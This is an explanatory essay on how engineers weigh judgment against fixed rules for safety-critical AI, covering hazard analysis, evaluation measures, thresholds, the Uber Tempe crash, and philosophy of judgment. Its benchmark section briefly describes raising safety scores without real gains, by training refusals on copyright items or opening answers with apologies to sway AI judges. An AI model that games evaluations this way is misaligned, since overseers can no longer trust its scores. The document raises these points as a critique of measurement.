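# Human judgment and fixed rules in engineering safety-critical AI systems

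## What judgment and rules are in safety engineering

Safety engineering means finding out how a system could hurt people and designing it so that it rarely does. Engineers do part of this work by following rules, such as a standard that lists the tests a product must pass. Where no rule settles the matter, they rely on engineering judgment, a trained ability to make sound decisions. This combination has worked well for older technologies. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, cites a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 so low that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

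Machine learning complicates this because engineers train the software on examples instead of writing its instructions, and they have begun to use it to control physical things. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (Anthony James, 2026) reports a talk in which the safety engineer Philip Koopman cited robotaxis and smart medical devices as cases already in use. Engineers disagree about how much the safety of these systems should depend on rules and how much on the judgment of the people who build, review and approve them.

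The National Academies define a system as safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for military systems, reserves the term for more severe failures, those that could kill or permanently disable someone, put at least three people in hospital, do significant environmental damage or cost $1 million or more. AI systems that meet both definitions include software that drives a truck or a robotaxi, a vision system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, and a model that reads medical scans, since a doctor who relies on it may miss a tumor.

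Engineers distinguish harm from a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A truck driving too close to the car ahead is in a hazardous state even if it doesn't crash. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so engineers can compare a very rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash on one scale. Safeguards lower the risk but seldom remove it, and what remains is the residual risk. "Safe" therefore means that the residual risk is below the level society will tolerate. That level differs between a passenger jet and the same aircraft in military service, and it also changes over time. The Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any airline could today.

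### The order of safety work

Safety work usually follows the same order, though engineers often return to earlier steps. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025) works through the whole process with one example, a self-driving semi truck on a freeway.

The team starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which it intends the system to work. The vehicle industry's definition, which the British standards body BSI repeats in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), covers limits of place, weather and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic. An automated truck's domain might be freeways, in daylight, in good weather. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must detect when these conditions no longer hold and then hand control to a human driver or reach a state of minimum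 risk. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe within its domain, they may have to narrow the domain. The National Academies point out that a truck relying on a learned vision system to notice fog will sometimes misjudge whether it is still inside its domain, because the vision system will sometimes be wrong. Dietterich (2025) notes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that general-purpose AI has no defined domain except in narrow applications.

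Next the team splits the domain into scenarios and works out what could go wrong in each. Suppose a car cuts in front of the truck from the left. This could lead to deaths in several ways. The truck may hit the car. If the truck brakes hard, the vehicle behind may hit it, and if it swerves, it may hit something alongside or leave the road.

For each hazard the team then estimates likelihood and severity. The Department of Defense has its programs combine the two in a table, where "catastrophic" includes any death:

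| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The table is easy to read, but choosing the row takes skill. The department prefers measured frequencies, but where nobody has the data, engineers pick a row by its loose verbal description. A Remote mishap is "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item"; an Improbable one is so unlikely that engineers can assume they may never see it. For a crash that could kill, choosing Improbable instead of Remote lowers the risk level from Serious to Medium. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious risk, but that agreement isn't required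 for a Medium one. Severity can also be hard to judge. Koopman (2024) asks how a design team should score a vehicle that blocks a fire truck, where the person who suffers may be in a burning house several streets away.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For the truck, Dietterich uses a limit of one death in 100 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 trucks, each on the road for ten hours a day, would cover those hours in 1,000 days, so if it just met the limit, it would kill someone on average a little more often than once every three years.

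Once the team has a target, it designs safeguards. The truck keeps a minimum following distance, slows when another vehicle overtakes it, and slows or changes lanes when one tailgates it. Each safeguard comes with requirements for how accurately the sensors detect the car ahead, how well the brakes perform, and how quickly the controller responds. The Department of Defense ranks safeguards by how well they work. A design that removes the hazard is best, followed by one that makes the harm rarer or milder, then an added protective device, then a warning. Signs, procedures, training and protective gear come last, and teams should avoid using them as the only defense against severe harm.

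The team verifies the truck by checking, in simulation and in tests of the real vehicle, that it meets the requirements. They validate it by checking whether a truck that meets those requirements is fit for the job. In civilian fields, a regulator may then have to certify the system. In US military programs, a designated official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and must accept it again if experience in service shows that the risk differs from the estimate. The department defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible authority is willing to accept without further safeguards.

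Learned components are hard to fit into this order because nobody writes down the full behavior they should have. Training data stand in for a specification, and no team can collect data for every case. Their failures are also statistical, so engineers can estimate how often a component errs but can't count on tracing each error to a fault and fixing it. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which they call excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The two rates are more than seven orders of magnitude apart, though the comparison is rough because other sensors may catch a misread image before the subsystem fails. The runway detector in Dietterich's aviation example had an estimated failure probability of about 6 in 1,000.

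### Three kinds of rule

Rules enter at almost every step of this work, and they differ in how much they leave to the person who applies them.

A prescriptive standard consists mainly of prescriptive steps, which are instructions to do particular things, or of required design features. Software illustrates why engineers want such standards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic and come from the design itself. The Department of Defense accepts that past data cannot give the failure probability of a software function, so it prescribes analysis and testing instead. If software controls dangerous equipment, nobody and nothing can intervene, and a failure could kill, the defense program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture,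 design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. An auditor can easily check whether the team did this work, but it is harder to tell whether the software is safe. The program manager can also leave the tasks undone, provided the program records the risk as High and someone with the authority formally accepts it.

A numerical limit sets a quantity and lets engineers choose how to meet it. Examples are a limit of one death in 100 million hours and a requirement that an automated car stay at least 2 meters from pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. Dietterich uses the 2-meter requirement to show how a limit can miss its purpose. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, the car's records show no violation, even though only the pedestrian's reflexes prevented one. Engineers could fix the rule by having the car also calculate what would have happened if the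 pedestrian had stood still, but someone has to notice the gap first.

Goal-based standards state what developers must achieve and leave them to show how they achieved it. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is largely goal-based. It requires developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

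Prescriptive steps and numerical limits are fixed rules. They state in advance what to do under given conditions and leave little to the judgment of the person applying them. A goal is also a rule, but the engineer has to work out most of how to meet it. Projects commonly use steps, limits and goals together. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for estimating how learned components perform in different situations, describes current industrial practice as a mix of statistical arguments for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest. Complete statistical evidence for a whole system is rare, and approvers do not usually ask for it.

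### What judgment is

Engineering judgment is a trained disposition to make sound, reasoned decisions where no procedure determines the answer. It differs from both arbitrary choice and calculation, as the truck can illustrate.

Suppose the company owns two identical test trucks and has to send one out first. The choice is arbitrary because there is no reason to prefer either truck, so the manager may as well toss a coin. Finding a truck's braking distance, by contrast, is a calculation. If the truck brakes from 25 meters per second (90 kilometers an hour) at a steady 5 meters per second squared, the distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 meters. Anyone who does the sum correctly gets the same answer, whatever their experience.

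The braking formula helps an engineer decide how long a gap the truck should keep from the car ahead, but it doesn't fully determine the answer. Brakes wear, roads get wet, and the sensors may pick up a slowing car late, which are all reasons for a longer gap. But other drivers are more likely to cut into a long gap, and cutting in is the hazard the team is trying to control. The engineer has reasons on both sides and no agreed formula for weighing them. The choice still differs from a coin toss, because colleagues can ask for the engineer's reasons and criticize them. Two competent engineers may choose different gaps without either having made an error, which couldn't happen with the braking calculation, though either choice may turn out to be wrong.

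The word "trained" in the definition matters because much of what experienced people know is never written down. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Mary Shaw (2026) recalls visiting a chemical company whose new central control room gave managers less control over the plant than they had expected. Experienced operators used to anticipate trouble when they walked through the plant and noticed a new smell or a change in a sound, which they couldn't do from the control room. Her example is about operating a plant rather than designing one, but Shaw finds the same problem in software design, where often only the people who made a design know the reasons behind it.

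People disagree about how far to rely on this kind of judgment. Some hold that judgment is part of competent engineering and that no set of rules can replace it. Others want fixed rules and numerical limits to bind engineers, regardless of their own judgment in a particular case. A third group takes a middle position and accepts judgment only if engineers write it down as an argument that other people can challenge.

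## What engineers decide when they frame a problem, choose measures and set thresholds

All three groups are arguing about the same decisions. Engineers have to frame the problem by deciding what the system is, where it will operate, who it could harm and what counts as a failure. They also have to choose an evaluation criterion, which is the quantity or test they will use to measure safety, and set a safety threshold, which is the value of that criterion at which the system counts as safe enough. A mistake in an early decision carries through to the later ones. For example, the evaluation criterion won't account for a hazard that engineers overlooked when they framed the problem. Setting a strict threshold does little good if they chose the wrong criterion.

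### Framing the problem

A team can draw the boundary of the system around the learned model alone, or widely enough to include the brakes, the human supervisor and the street. The narrow boundary is convenient because a data scientist can test the model without fieldwork. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, argues for the wider one because a model can do harm only through the machine it controls or the person who acts on its output. The chapter uses safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at high pressure can make even a thin-walled tank safer, but engineers who have framed the problem as weak walls may never consider adding one.

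The same thing can happen with a car that can't identify an object 100 meters ahead. Engineers who treat the vision system as the whole problem will try to make it more accurate. The National Academies suggest having the car slow down and look again from closer, with brighter headlights at night. Only a team designing the whole car can choose that solution.

Engineers can't fully describe operating conditions by listing roads and weather, because a vehicle on public roads will sometimes meet things its designers have never seen, such as a new type of vehicle, even inside its operational design domain. They therefore add a novelty detector, software that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. To train and test it, they have to guess how new objects might differ from familiar ones, for example in height, color or speed, and gather examples that vary in those ways. The detector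 may miss an object that differs in a way the team didn't think of. The National Academies say that nobody can check these guesses before the system is in use. As a partial check on the requirements as a whole, they suggest having several teams write them separately and seeing whether the results agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams share a background, since they may all overlook the same thing.

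A team's decision about who could be harmed affects which data it collects and which injuries it counts. A medical imaging model trained on data from patients at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. A team that considered only the university hospital's patients will underestimate the risk to the others. People also disagree about what is harmful. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that demographic groups sometimes differ systematically in how harmful they rate the same scenario. They argue that test designers should treat this disagreement as information about whose values a test reflects, rather than as noise.

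Every way of framing a problem leaves out some hazards, sometimes without anyone deciding to. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method. They found that 170 (81 percent) tested only for risks that researchers had already identified, and another 33 tested for new forms of familiar risks. Five covered problems that other branches of machine learning had documented but safety testers rarely examined, and only two looked for failures nobody had anticipated. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but the imbalance is so large that it would remain even if many benchmarks were misclassified. Only about a third of the benchmarks came with an explicit statement of what they miss.

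Leaving a hazard out can be reasonable, since no team can analyze everything. An omission is more dangerous when nobody knows about it. Formal hazard analysis methods help people think systematically, but they can't guarantee a complete list of hazards. The Carnegie Mellon chapter warns that teams that do the analysis only to satisfy a regulator may list mainly the hazards they have already dealt with.

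### Choosing a measure

A system can have high average accuracy and still fail often in dangerous cases. Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, 9,900 taken in daytime and 100 at night. The detector gets 10 of the daytime images and 30 of the night images wrong. Its overall accuracy is 99.6 percent, but it fails on 30 percent of the night images. Standard training makes this more likely because learning algorithms minimize the average error over all the training data, trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The National Academies recommend setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with the strictest targets where errors do the most harm.

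A team could go further and judge the system by its worst case, but this has drawbacks too. A model that has to do tolerably well under every possible mix of conditions may become so cautious that it performs poorly in most of them. The team can also test only the cases it thinks of, so it may miss worse ones.

Engineers also choose whether to test the AI alone or together with the people who use it. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticizes LabSafety Bench, whose developers judged current models unsafe for use in laboratories partly because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour objects that a model doesn't have to work alone. If a researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and the AI spots 70 percent, both miss a hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of the time, so an AI that fails the benchmark could still cut missed hazards by more than two thirds.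 Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent.

The 6 percent figure assumes that the two miss hazards independently. If the AI missed everything the researcher missed, the pair would still miss 20 percent, the same as the researcher alone. People may also pay less attention when they think software is watching, a risk that Radpour acknowledges. With independent errors, the researcher's detection rate would have to fall from 80 percent to below a third before the pair missed more than that 20 percent, since (1 − 1/3) × 0.3 = 0.2. That is a large drop, but some human supervisors do become that inattentive. A team can't learn which of these situations it is in by testing the AI alone. The National Academies found that machine learning researchers mostly evaluate models in isolation, and that methods for evaluating a whole system in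 its real setting barely exist.

Teams also have to choose between benchmarks and data from real use. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they put nobody at risk. Field data measure what matters more directly, but teams can collect them only once the system is in use, when it may already have hurt someone. Benchmarks can differ widely from real use. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68 percent gave the model isolated, single-turn tasks, whereas real users hold conversations. In 79 percent, the main or only result was a pass rate or something similar, and only 36 benchmarks graded how severe the failures were.

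A pass rate also doesn't account for how often each situation comes up. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good response 12.5 percent of the time. But they estimated the total potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times as high, largely because they put ChatGPT's share of users at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent. Per conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 appears somewhat worse by their figures. These estimates are rough and depend on assumptions about how often teenagers use each product, but which model looks safer changes with whether one compares failure rates in these scenarios, total harm or harm per conversation.

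The most detailed recent evidence on how measures go wrong also comes from chatbots, specifically from benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The stakes differ from those of a truck on a freeway, but the testers also have to define a failure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five such benchmarks, each with its own set of requests and its own scorer, an AI model with instructions for judging the answers. They collected answers from 13 open models and had all five scorers judge every answer. On one set of requests, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97 percent of the answers unsafe, while the other four rated between 12 and 45 percent of the same answers unsafe. The harshest scorer treats almost any answer as a failure, while the most lenient one looks for specific harmful details. Both definitions are defensible,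 and a developer could quote either result.

The choice of requests and scorer mattered less for models at the extremes. After the researchers excluded the scorer that failed nearly everything, the safest model and two of the least safe kept roughly the same rank in every combination. In the middle, one model adapted for finance ranged over nine of the 13 places. The benchmarks' results also agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud, but poorly on privacy and hate. The benchmarks can therefore help a buyer reject an unusually unsafe model, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two similar ones.

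A single score can also blend several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, a suite of tests that reports one overall score. Four of its datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three, models passed 92 to 94 percent of the items on average, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. The fourth, HarmBench, still separated them. The researchers predicted models' results on unseen items better when they treated refusing direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text as separate abilities, rather than as a single tendency to refuse. About a quarter of HarmBench's items concern copyright, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it to refuse those without making it any less likely to help with a chemical weapon.

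A measure can improve without safety improving in many other ways, most of which don't require cheating. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which starting an answer with an apology could shift an AI judge's preferences by up to 98 percent. They also cite Ren and colleagues, who found that many safety scores rise with a model's general ability, so a better score may only mean a more capable model. The National Academies describe an image classifier that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It would do well on any test where the bears stand in snow. Engineers can catch this shortcut by changing the backgrounds if they suspect it.

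*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who develop safety benchmarks, safety is hard to measure partly because what counts as a safe answer depends on values and context, whereas a test of ability more often has a correct answer. For physical systems, the National Academies conclude that general performance scores are usually not enough, and that engineers need measures for specific tasks and operating conditions.

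### Setting a threshold

Once a team has chosen a measure, it must decide what value is good enough, which usually means trading one kind of error for another. A pedestrian detector gives each object a score for how likely it is to be a person, and engineers choose the score at which the car brakes. If they lower it, the car brakes for more of the people in its path, but also for more shadows and plastic bags.

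Take an invented case in which a car's vision system makes 100,000 detections, of which 100 are real pedestrians. The engineers are choosing between two settings:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 1 | 5 |
| Needless stops | 500 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 99.499% | 99.975% |

B is more accurate, with 25 errors to A's 501, but accuracy gives equal weight to a missed pedestrian and a needless stop. Let *m* be the average harm from a miss and *s* the average harm from a needless stop. The total harm is then *m* + 500*s* under A and 5*m* + 20*s* under B. A does less harm only if 480*s* < 4*m*, which means a needless stop must do less than 1/120 of the harm of a miss.

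That ratio depends on how fast the car is going, how closely other cars follow, and how often a second sensor catches a person the first one missed, so it can't be worked out from the detection data. A needless stop does almost no harm on an empty street at 20 mph, so A is clearly better there, but on a busy freeway a sudden stop could cause a pileup, and B might be better. Radpour calls false alarms mere friction compared with missed hazards. That is plausible for software that shows a scientist one warning too many, but less so for a car that can brake hard in traffic.

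The answer also depends on how many pedestrians there are. Suppose the error rates stay the same but the car drives downtown, where 1,000 of every 100,000 detections are people. A now misses 10 of them and B misses 50, while the number of needless stops hardly changes. A is safer if a needless stop does less than about 1/12 of the harm of a miss. On a road with only 10 pedestrians per 100,000 detections, that limit is about 1/1,200. A team that changes the operating conditions may therefore need to change the threshold, even if the detector works as before.

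A detector's scores are useful for setting a threshold only if they match reality, so that statements scored at 99 percent are true 99 percent of the time. Engineers adjust the scores to achieve this, using an assumed mix of situations. If the real mix is different, a 99 percent threshold no longer gives the reliability they intended.

The miss rates estimated from counts of missed pedestrians are uncertain as well. One miss among 100 people is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 5 percent. Published results often leave out such ranges. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues, who found that only 16 percent of the benchmarks they examined used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

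A better detector could reduce both kinds of error, but it would cost more. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a learned component as a compromise between the cost of collecting more data, the errors that remain, and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design, for example with another sensor. Even the better of two settings may not be safe enough for the road, and showing that it is safe enough takes far more evidence than 100 pedestrians can provide.

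### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its findings show failures in how Uber framed the problem, chose criteria and set thresholds, though the NTSB didn't divide Uber's decisions this way.

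At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, a modified Volvo SUV with one human operator behind the wheel was traveling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; software labels her a vehicle |
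| 5.2 | 44.6 | New label: unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New label: vehicle, standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New label: bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Software predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | New label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
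| 1.2 | 43.2 | New label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Delay ends; car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the wheel |

The framing failure was that the software's design didn't allow for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might intend to cross the road. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only while it kept labeling that person a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label. Each time her label changed, the software also discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new, motionless object while she walked steadily across the road.

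Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. State law and signs on the median prohibited crossing there, but the median also had brick paving that looked like a path. Uber used motorized dummies to train its operators for jaywalkers, but it did not account for jaywalkers in its software design.

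Uber's design allowed emergency braking only when it could prevent a collision altogether. If a crash was unavoidable, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had a legitimate concern about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for no reason. Its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with test cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking played a part. The agency accepted that briefly holding back a maneuver could make technical sense in a system under development. But in effect, Uber's criterion treated hitting someone at 20 mph as no better than hitting them at 40, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive the slower impact.

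The software declared an emergency if the braking needed to avoid a collision exceeded either of two thresholds, 7 meters per second squared for deceleration or 5 meters per second cubed for how quickly the deceleration built up. It then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. The car traveled about 19 meters during the delay.

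Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the crash. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking immediately within Uber's two limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low 30s, mainly because the braking could build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber let braking build up faster, and under that looser limit the impact speed would have fallen to the low 20s.

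Uber relied on the operator to make up for these weaknesses, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

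The safety of the design therefore depended on both the car and the operator, but Uber had done little to find out how well operators paid attention. It had cameras facing them but rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off during self-driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

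After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalkers and to keep an object's history when its label changed. It removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when that would only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. That result doesn't show how often the car would have braked needlessly at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe.

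## The case that judgment cannot be replaced by rules

Uber's engineers had no rule for whether a car should brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so they had to decide for themselves, and they decided badly. People who think judgment is irreplaceable can accept that engineers often decide badly. They claim that people would still have to make such decisions even with more rules, because somebody has to see which rule fits the case and notice when none does.

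### Davis's plea for judgment

The philosopher Michael Davis (2011), in *A Plea for Judgment*, describes a person who knows everything engineers know but lacks engineering judgment. Such a person would be useful in the way a reference book is, but wouldn't be a competent engineer, because they would lack the disposition to act as competent engineers do. Someone without that disposition might know that a rubber seal stiffens in the cold but never think to check the forecast before a launch.

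Davis distinguishes judgment from discretion, which is the freedom to pick when no option is better than another, and from decision procedures, such as doing a sum or looking up a word in a dictionary. Engineers need judgment when their reasons conflict and no procedure would settle the matter.

Two engineers can disagree without either having made a mistake. Davis gives the example of two structural engineers who prefer different designs for a skyscraper but consider each other's choices competent. He thinks a client should take both designs seriously.

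Judgment can also be fast. A skilled archer can hit the center of a distant target five times in under a minute, in a changing wind, without deliberating over each shot. An experienced engineer may see at once that a design won't work. Davis counts both as judgment but advises against calling it intuition, because people use that word for inborn instincts and supposedly infallible insights. An engineer's gut feeling that a seal won't hold comes from experience and may be wrong.

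Aristotle's practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is closer to what Davis has in mind. It is the ability to respond well to any situation, drawing on general knowledge and the particulars of the case. But practical wisdom covers the whole of life, whereas a person can have good judgment in one area and poor judgment in another. Other writers treat practical wisdom and judgment as the same. For example, a columnist in *Structure* magazine, who complains that engineering codes have become too long and prescriptive, wants *phronesis* to govern engineers' technical work. Davis's narrower idea is more useful for safety, because an employer can ask whether someone makes good decisions about brakes without assessing their whole character.

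Davis accepts a role for rules. He defines a profession's ethics as the morally permissible standards that its members, at their most rational, want all the others to follow, even if that means having to follow them too. Most technical standards fit this definition. Chemists benefit from sharing one notation, even if someone could devise a better one, because they can read each other's work without translating it. A researcher who makes up results lies to the public and takes unfair advantage of colleagues who did the work.

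Most standards need interpretation, and Davis argues that engineers must know a standard's purpose to interpret it properly. The 2-meter rule for automated cars, for example, fails in its purpose if a pedestrian has to jump out of the way. When two standards conflict, their wording may not settle which one to follow. Since part of a standard's purpose is usually to maintain fair cooperation, Davis concludes that nobody can be a good engineer without ethics. One could object that a cynical engineer might understand a standard's purpose and still evade it. Davis can answer this objection only because he treats judgment as a disposition to act well, since the cynic would also have judgment if it were a kind of knowledge.

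Davis admits that he has no positive theory of judgment. The best definition he knows is Harold Brown's, which describes judgment as an ability to assess a situation and its evidence and "come to a reasonable decision without following rules". He finds this unsatisfactory because "without following rules" is only a negative description. Saying that engineers weigh their reasons does not help him either, because they have no scales or unit of weight, and if they had both, weighing would be another calculation.

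Davis sees some promise in two theories of legal reasoning. According to Stephen Toulmin, a claim backed by relevant evidence stands until someone rebuts it. According to Ronald Dworkin, a judge looks for the reading of the law that best fits its parts into a coherent and morally acceptable whole. Davis isn't sure that either theory works outside the law, and he notes that Toulmin's theory explains how people choose among options but not how they invent new ones, and inventing options is a large part of design. Without a theory of how judgment works, it is hard to tell an engineer who is using judgment from one who is guessing with confidence. Davis would look at the engineer's training and experience, which are indirect evidence of judgment.

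### The regress argument

Kant made a much older argument, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), that rules can never work without judgment. He defines judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule, and argues that no set of rules can supply it. Suppose a company requires its trucks to slow down on wet roads. The driver must still judge whether a particular road is wet. The company could add a rule defining "wet", but applying that rule would also take judgment.

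1. To apply the rule, someone has to decide whether this particular road is wet.
2. The company can add a second rule that a road is wet if it has standing water on it. Someone then has to decide whether a thin film in the wheel ruts is standing water.
3. A third rule can set a minimum depth of one millimeter. Someone then has to decide where to measure, and whether one puddle is enough.
4. Any further rule will also be general, so someone will have to decide whether it covers this road.
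5. Either the series never ends and nobody can act, or it ends with a rule that someone applies without another rule for applying it.

People do act on rules, so they must apply some of them without further rules. Kant used this to explain how a doctor, a judge or a ruler can know many excellent rules, even well enough to teach them, and still make mistakes in applying them. He thought judgment was a natural talent that people can exercise but can't be taught.

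Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a sharper version of this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil is correct up to 1,000 but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, believing that this continues the same pattern. The teacher can explain the instruction, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Given a strange enough interpretation, any series of numbers fits the instruction. If people always had to interpret a rule before following it, no rule could ever settle what to do. Yet after enough training, most pupils simply write 1,002 after 1,000. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show it in what they ordinarily call following the rule or going against it.

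Philosophers disagree about what follows from the regress of rules. Margolis (2013), in *The Regress Argument in Kant, Wittgenstein, and the Pittsburgh "Pragmatists"*, argues that Kant was untroubled by the regress because his wider theory of knowledge entitled him to dismiss it, whereas Wittgenstein took apart the way of thinking that produces it. Some readers of Wittgenstein think the regress shows that taking part in a shared practice is more basic than following a rule. McCullagh (2002), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Practices*, objects that if there is a regress for rules, there is one for practices too. An apprentice who has watched a hundred inspections still has to work out what counts as doing the same thing at the next one.

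For engineers, the more important limit is that adding 2 takes no judgment in Davis's sense, since arithmetic is one of his own examples of a decision procedure. The regress shows that people apply rules without further rules even when they do sums, but not that applying a rule takes experience or involves competing reasons. If operators must shut down a reactor when the coolant passes a set temperature, someone has to read a gauge, but trained operators will nearly always read it the same way. Someone who wants fixed rules to bind engineers can accept the whole argument and reply that good rules leave only decisions this easy.

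The regress also doesn't show whose judgment to rely on. Engineers can consult colleagues and spend months choosing the shutdown temperature, so that an operator doesn't have to choose it in a few seconds. The rule moves most of the judgment from the operator to the engineers, which may be what safety requires. Davis needs something stronger than the regress, namely evidence that the engineering decisions that rules leave open are often hard.

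### Expertise and engineering knowledge

Some of the evidence comes from studies of skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that people depend less on rules as they get better at something. They described five stages of skill, often using driving as an example. A novice changes gear at set speeds. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and a competent driver picks a goal and plans how to reach it. A proficient driver coming into a wet curve senses that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert does the right thing without having to decide.

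The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out at about one a second, and he still more than held his own. The brothers also described flight instructors who taught students a fixed order for scanning the instruments. Researchers who tracked the instructors' eyes found that the instructors didn't follow this order themselves.

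Kaplan's games suggest that an expert can play well without much conscious calculation, but they involved only one player, who may have been following rules unconsciously. Chess and driving give quick feedback, whereas an engineer who judges that a truck will kill fewer than one person in 100 million hours may not find out before retiring whether that was right. Experts who get little feedback can be confidently wrong. Design also takes months, so engineers have time to check their first impressions. The Dreyfuses' account therefore fits a test driver better than a committee approving a braking system.

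In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, describes how American engineers learned to specify the way an airplane should handle. Around 1918, pilots could tell that one plane flew well and another badly, but designers couldn't turn those opinions into specifications. Over the next 25 years, engineers and test pilots looked for measurable quantities that matched the pilots' opinions. One of the most useful was stick force per g, how hard a pilot has to pull on the control stick for each unit of acceleration. By 1943, engineers had written requirements that a designer could meet without knowing how to fly.

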